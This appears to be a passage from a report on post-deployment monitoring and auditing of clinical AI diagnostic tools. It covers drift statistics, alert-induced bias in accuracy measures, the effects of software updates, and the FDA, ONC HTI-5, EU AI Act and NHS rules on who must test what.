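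To monitor inputs, the system used a neural network to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then measured how far the list was from the average with a statistic called Hotelling's T². At one trust it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays (8.7%), mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other visible problems. Because the researchers had set the threshold so that a little under a tenth of ordinary images would exceed it, these alarms identify unusual X-rays but don't show that the inputs had changed over time.

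The researchers monitored the programs' answers with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a running total that allowed for each patient's age and sex. If a patient had a 10% expected chance of a positive answer, a positive answer added 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracted 0.10. The total tends to fall while the program behaves as before and to climb if the odds of a positive answer double. The researchers used a similar chart to detect halved odds. Four alarms went off across the two programs, but some may be due to chance, because there were many charts and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm.

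The system also tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted the programs' answers over ten sessions. Acceptance was stable at one trust, but at the other the fitted trend rose from about 71% to 83%. The readers there may have become too trusting, or learned when the programs were right. Luis and colleagues had no reference standard, so they could not tell which.

The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted the second trust's data, so the results for inputs and answers come from only one trust. A hospital that may have to investigate an error months later should keep its monitoring records for much longer.

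### When an alert changes the outcome

Even a reference standard can mislead once doctors act on a program's alerts. Suppose a program predicts which patients will go into septic shock. Of 1,000 patients, 40 would go into shock without treatment. The program flags 24 of these 40, along with 96 other patients. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 12 cases of shock.

| | Without early treatment | With early treatment |
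|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 24 | 12 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 96 | 108 |
| Unflagged patients who go into shock | 16 | 16 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Apparent PPV | 20% | 10% |

A program that has not changed can look worse because it helped patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. In relative terms, this made the program's sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was and its positive predictive value about 65% lower. A hospital could abandon a useful program because of such figures.

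Withholding the alerts for a random group of patients would give a fair measure, but it is hard to justify once doctors rely on them. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses counting only patients who received no extra treatment. But these patients may differ from the rest, because doctors tend to treat the people they worry about most. Tracking whether fewer patients go into shock doesn't show whether the program is still accurate either, since even an accurate program may have no effect if doctors ignore it.

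Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true PPV = apparent PPV − E/a,

where a is the share of patients flagged and E is the program's effect on the share who go into shock. In the example, E is 2.8% − 4.0% = −1.2% and a is 12%, so the true PPV is 10% + 10% = 20%. In practice, nobody observes the 4.0%, so staff have to estimate how well the treatment works from patients who did and didn't receive it. An unrecorded difference between those patients would spoil the estimate. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, which rules out sepsis scores that change every few minutes.

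The bias can also make a program look better than it is. If a program predicts that a patient will die and doctors give up treatment as a result, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a program can harm patients in this way and still have a good AUROC after launch. The problem mainly affects programs that predict future illness rather than those that detect existing conditions, since treating a broken hip doesn't remove the fracture from the X-ray that the program read.

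### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

Some makers want their programs to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, found that programs could handle about 42% of X-rays this way on average, with a sensitivity of 97.8% for abnormal ones. One such product, from Oxipit, has approval in Europe, but British rules still require a person to sign each report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

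Hospitals usually find errors in a report by comparing it with another reader's. If the program reports alone, there is no human report to compare with its own. Nash and colleagues doubt that hospitals can rely on incident reports instead, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the program classified as normal.

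Suppose a program reports 21,000 X-rays a year as normal and radiologists re-read a random 5% of them, about 20 a week. If 0.5% of the reports are wrong, they will find about five errors a year, or about ten if the error rate doubles. Re-reading at this rate would quickly reveal a serious breakdown but be slow to reveal a gradual decline. Staff could also re-read X-rays on which a second program disagrees with the first, as with Stanford's monitoring ensemble, but this should not replace the random sample.

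Radiologists should not know which X-rays the program has already called normal, so staff can mix these X-rays into the ordinary reading list. Nash and colleagues also suggest mixed lists because they worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will become less sure of what a normal one looks like.

### After an update

A new version of a program can be better on average and still cause problems. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a tuberculosis program on the same X-rays of 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the new version also gave higher scores to healthy people.

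| Version and alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A clinic that installed the update and kept its old threshold would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis but also had 553 more false alerts. With the new threshold, the two versions performed about equally well.

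Both versions read the same X-rays, so differences between patients can't explain the result. This is the main advantage of a fixed test set, a collection of past cases with known diagnoses that staff run through every new version. The set also shows which answers have changed. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on 117,709 examinations. Among 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 with the new version and 11 dropped below 10. Among 200 cancers that appeared later, 23 rose to 10 and 24 dropped below it. The number of later cancers scoring 10 therefore fell by only one, although almost a quarter of them had moved. Staff should read the cases that got worse, in case they have something in common.

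Updates to other equipment can also change how well an AI program performs. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade to image-processing software whose effect on the pictures people could hardly see. Afterwards, an AI program recalled about four times as many women, until researchers reset its threshold. The paper's own audit of 498 British mammography machines found up to seven software versions in use on a single model of machine. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, new ultrasound software raised the AUROC of two breast-cancer AI models and lowered that of a third from 0.894 to 0.847.

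| What has changed | What staff should repeat |
|---|---|
| The server or supporting software | A few stored cases, whose answers should match the earlier ones |
| The program's version | The whole fixed test set, the choice of threshold, the subgroup tests and any cases that failed before, followed by a silent run |
| A scanner, laboratory analyser or image-processing setting | The comparison of inputs, the share of patients flagged, and accuracy in new patients |
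| The language model inside a diagnostic system | The fixed cases, including versions with reworded questions and misleading hints |

Rerunning a few stored cases is worthwhile even if the program itself hasn't changed. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch, a common software library, processed images differently and changed the results. They now send ten test examinations with each program so that hospitals can confirm they get the expected answers.

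Language models need broader checks because a hospital may use one model for many tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends monitoring abilities that several tasks share, such as summarising a record, instead of every use separately. Staff who find a fault in summarising could then warn everyone who relies on the model's summaries.

Staff should keep the fixed test set away from the maker, who could tune the program to it. They should store the files in their original format, because converting them can change the program's answers. They should add each newly discovered failure to the set but keep the old cases so that results remain comparable. The set can't contain images from a scanner the hospital has just bought, so after a change of equipment staff should also test the program on images from recent patients.

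## Who is responsible for the checks, and who has the means to do them?

Each party involved with a diagnostic program can do only part of an audit. The maker knows how the program is built but rarely learns what patients turned out to have. The hospital can find out what its patients had but usually can't inspect the program's inner workings. Laws and contracts determine who must check what, and they sometimes assign a duty to someone who lacks the information to carry it out.

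### What each party can see and test

| | Can usually see | Can test | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Code, weights, training data, customers' complaints | The model itself, and its accuracy on data from partner hospitals | Later diagnoses of most customers' patients |
| Hospital | Its own records, its data feed, the program's answers | Accuracy in its own patients; how staff respond to alerts | Weights, training data, faults found at other hospitals |
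| Clinician | One patient and one answer | Whether the answer fits that patient | How often the program is wrong |
| Regulator | What the maker submits, and incident reports | The maker's evidence, which it can ask the maker to extend | Everyday accuracy at each hospital |

Agyei distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, and a single missed diagnosis can involve all of them. Suppose a laboratory renames its lactate test, a sepsis program stops receiving the results, and a patient dies without an alert. A court would decide whether anyone owes the family compensation (legal liability). A medical board might ask whether the doctor should have recognised the sepsis anyway (professional accountability). The hospital's managers would have to explain why nobody was counting missing results (institutional governance). A regulator could examine whether the maker should have built in a warning.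 Agyei's framework, which she presents as a proposal, also covers who investigates the incident and who tells the patient. Not every duty in it is already law.

### Devices, updates and exemptions under FDA rules

Most software that reads medical images counts as a medical device, so the FDA regulates it. Makers usually bring it to the American market through the 510(k) process, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They can often do this by testing the software's accuracy on stored scans, without showing that it improves patients' outcomes.

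Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for stronger evidence on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 could be linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and only 3 had an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. Some devices, such as programs that sharpen images, have little need for a trial that measures death rates. A search like this will also miss some studies, but even if it missed nine out of ten outcome studies, only about 2% of the devices would have one.

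Makers can also get updates approved in advance. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and how the maker will test each one and limit the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. FDA guidance advises makers to tell users what each update changed. A hospital needs that notice in time to rerun its own tests, because an update that stays within an approved plan can still make the hospital's alert threshold unsuitable.

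Some programs need no FDA review. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software for health professionals if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption can cover some programs that work from health records, but not those that analyse X-rays. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026.

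The second condition assumes that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation can judge it without relying on the software. This is plausible for a tool that displays a guideline beside a patient's potassium result, but much less so for a language model whose written reasons may omit whatever produced its answer.

The FDA also requires hospitals to report deaths to which a device may have contributed. Staff can easily recognise a broken infusion pump as a possible cause, but they may mistake a missed diagnosis for bad luck, particularly if nobody stored the program's score.

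### The repeal of the American disclosure rule

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a certification program for health-record software. The program is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. The program's rules on predictive tools took effect on January 1, 2025, according to ONC (2023).

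Under these rules, certified software that offers a tool such as a sepsis score has to give users 31 items of information about the tool, which together are often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists items such as who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and what data its makers used to train and test it. The description has to be in plain language. In a letter to the government, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

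In October 2026 ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, which will remove this requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. The old requirement remains in force until then.

The change is part of a broader deregulation. ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, so ONC dropped many of its other plans but kept the one for model cards. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that total doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

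Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons for removing the cards. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, that compliance work discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety.

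The commenters have the better argument, because an auditor can compare a description of training data with the hospital's own patients before the program goes live, even if a nurse on a night shift has no use for it. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also a weak argument for software the FDA doesn't review. The cards did have limits, because the software's makers wrote them and a plain-language summary can't show how a program will perform in a particular hospital.

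The repeal makes another federal duty harder to fulfil. The rule against discrimination requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. From December 28 hospitals will still have to look for these inputs, but the certification rule will no longer require the makers of their record software to disclose the use of specific demographic data in a model card.

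A hospital can ask for the same information in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 items at purchase and again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital that depends on one health records company has much less bargaining power, so the repeal is likely to widen the gap between them.

### European and British duties

The EU's AI Act treats an AI program as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. The Act requires the maker to give the hospital instructions that state the program's accuracy, the known circumstances that can reduce it, the input data the program needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also explain how people should oversee the program.

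The hospital must also assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the program. It has to monitor the program's use, warn the maker about risks and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. It must make sure the input data are suitable, but only as far as it controls them. This limit is sensible because a hospital can repair its own data feed but can't correct the training data.

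Makers and hospitals do not yet have to meet these requirements for AI in medical devices. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set a start date of August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2, 2028. EU device law already requires makers to supply instructions and monitor their products after sale.

The Act gives public authorities much deeper access than it gives hospitals. Authorities can obtain a maker's training data and, if other ways of checking the program have failed, its source code. A hospital that suspects a shortcut would have to persuade the maker or an authority to investigate.

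In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and it has enforced stricter rules on monitoring after sale since June 2025. In England, NHS safety standards require the maker to write a safety case, which lists the hazards it has identified and how it has controlled them, and the hospital to write its own for the setting where it will use the software. The hospital therefore starts from the maker's list and can concentrate on the hazards that its own wards add. The maker and the hospital each need a clinician to take responsibility for their safety case.

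| Rules | What the maker has to tell the hospital | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Intended use, instructions and warnings; guidance also recommends describing updates | In force, though the guidance isn't binding |
| ONC certification | The 31 items on the model card | In force until December 28 |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, known limits, input requirements and oversight measures | Not yet in force for medical devices |
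| NHS safety standards in England | Known hazards and the measures that control them | In force |

None of these rules entitles a hospital to a program's weights or requires the maker to publish the program's accuracy at every hospital that uses it.

### Voluntary schemes

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a program and looked for bias, to test it locally where they can, and to keep monitoring it after launch. It also encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. A good reporting system could give hospitals the warnings from other sites that users of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine lacked. However, the guidance is voluntary,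 and a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation.

URAC, another accreditation body, offers accreditation for health care AI, with separate requirements for developers and for organisations that use their products. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes going through it. Such accreditors mainly examine an organisation's governance, such as its policies, records and assignment of duties. A hospital could have an excellent committee and still use a sepsis program that misses two-thirds of cases, so accreditation can't replace testing the program on patients.

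Accreditation can still be useful. An accreditor can check that a hospital has named someone to receive fault reports, which no accuracy test would reveal. A small hospital that lacks the staff to examine a vendor could also treat accreditation as a minimum requirement.

### Who pays when the program is wrong?

In a brief on liability for clinical AI published in November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) argues that physicians, developers and the organisations that use AI have distinct responsibilities, and that each should answer for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA objects to expecting physicians to prevent all the harm from AI when others control much of how it is built and introduced.

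The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from sharing the liability. The evidence on automation bias still supports its argument, since even trained doctors often accept wrong advice. But the AMA's head also wants physicians to remain in the loop, and the two positions are compatible only if a doctor's duty is limited to what a doctor can check. It would be fair to blame a doctor for ignoring a patient's obvious symptoms because the score was low, but not for being unaware that the laboratory had changed its units.

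People who work with these programs disagree about whether the clinician should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues report this disagreement among 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates, who took part in three focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston in 2025. Only about 11% of the people invited took part, so the study can show that the disagreement exists but not how common each view is.

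Ulizio and colleagues describe a Texas law that requires health care workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review AI-generated records closely. A doctor can read a generated note and correct it, but close reading achieves little for a risk score because the doctor sees only a number.

The EU is moving some of the burden to makers. Its new product liability law, which covers software, applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard for the injured person to prove. This makes opacity a legal risk for makers and gives them a reason to keep good test records. The patient still has to show that a defect is likely, so the outcome of a case could depend on the scores and version numbers a hospital has stored.

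### How many hospitals do the tests?

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of those used models from the company that made their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. So about a quarter of all the hospitals surveyed were using models without reporting a local accuracy test (0.65 × 0.39 ≈ 0.25).

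Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test their models, as were those that belonged to a health system or built models themselves. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found higher figures overall: about four in five hospitals tested for accuracy and three in four for bias. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, so a hospital that checked a few dozen records could give the same answer as one that spent six months running a model in the background without using its results in care.

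Participants in the Houston focus groups worried about the same divide, especially those who worked in safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Developers mostly validate programs at rich centres like their own. Participants cited Epic's sepsis model as an example of the harm from poor validation. Frequent false alarms can make staff distrust later programs, including good ones.

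Testing before launch is also more common than continued checking. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the program afterwards. Yesil doesn't name the review, so the claim is hard to check.

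The finding also supports a narrower claim than Yesil's title. Researchers often write up a project soon after launch and may leave out routine arrangements, so some of the hospitals could have had oversight that nobody described. Some hospitals do have oversight, including the Mayo Clinic and the Canadian hospitals that use PACS-AI. Even if the 12 projects were a random sample and none had any oversight, the true share of projects with oversight could be as high as 22%.

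Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the health sector wants the US health department to help hospitals govern AI and evaluate products. Four months later, the department finalised the repeal of the model card requirement.

### Should every hospital test its own programs?

The main argument for local testing is that no outside test covers a hospital's own data feed, patients and working habits. Only local tests could have shown how much the right threshold for Epic's second sepsis model varied between health systems. Local tests also produce records that make later disputes easier to settle.

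An American insurance pilot shows how useful such records can be, although it involved no diagnosis. In Medicare's WISeR program, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If both figures describe the same requests, clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%, which the final decisions alone would not have revealed. Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies within three months, but it didn't announce this, and the public learned of it through a lawsuit over the records.

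Many hospitals can't do the checks well, which is the case against leaving all the checks to each hospital. A small hospital, for example, may see too few patients with sepsis in a year to measure its program's sensitivity precisely.

Separate tests also duplicate a lot of work. If each of the 731 hospitals that used Epic's second version in August 2025 gave one analyst three months to test it, the testing would take about 183 years of work in total. Hospitals in the same health system would share some of that work, but many of the tests would still check for the same faults in the shared design.

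### Shared testing centres

In 2023 Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of laboratories that would test health AI on behalf of hospitals. A shared laboratory could employ the few people who can examine code and weights, and a maker may be more willing to open its program to one secure laboratory than to hundreds of hospitals. The laboratory could also keep a secret set of test cases with a strong reference standard and use them to compare competing products.

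A centre could also pool patients from many small hospitals to get more precise results, but the pooled figure can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose 20 hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients with sepsis. The program catches 60% of cases at 19 of them but 30% at the twentieth, because a blood test there has the wrong code. The pooled figure is still 58.5%. A centre that works only with stored data would never see the coding fault, so passing the centre's checks wouldn't justify skipping the local silent run.

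Critics also worry about who would run the centres. If large academic hospitals and technology companies set the tests, they could favour their own products or make entry expensive for smaller rivals. The test patients might again come mainly from rich hospitals. Public funding and a rule against organisations testing their own products would reduce these risks, but somebody would have to pay to represent sicker and poorer populations properly.

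### Results by site

A third proposal is to require makers to publish their program's results at each site. A hospital could then look for a site with similar patients and equipment instead of relying on an average. Buyers could also take wide differences between sites as a warning to expect a difficult installation. This would be especially useful in poorer countries, where, as Lunde points out, FDA clearance often allows the use of programs that nobody has tested on local patients.

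Publishing results takes little work once they exist, but often they don't. A maker may know how many alerts its program raised at a hospital without knowing which patients had sepsis. A duty on makers alone would therefore require them to publish information that only hospitals can collect. A better rule would also require hospitals that use the program to report a minimum set of results, along with the version, the threshold and the definition of the disease they used.

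Even then, small sites would produce erratic figures, and hospitals with sicker patients could look as if they had installed the program badly. Makers would have a reason to prefer sites where the program was likely to do well, and a hospital might fear that a poor result would lead to lawsuits. Regulators could limit these problems by requiring results from every site above a certain size, with confidence intervals and a description of the patients.

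The three proposals are largely complementary. Shared centres are best placed to examine the model and test each new version, while published results would show how much its accuracy varies between hospitals. Every hospital would still need to check its own data feed, threshold and staffing, but a small one could do this in a short silent run if others had already done the expensive work. Without such help, a duty to test everything locally would mostly favour hospitals that can already afford the tests.
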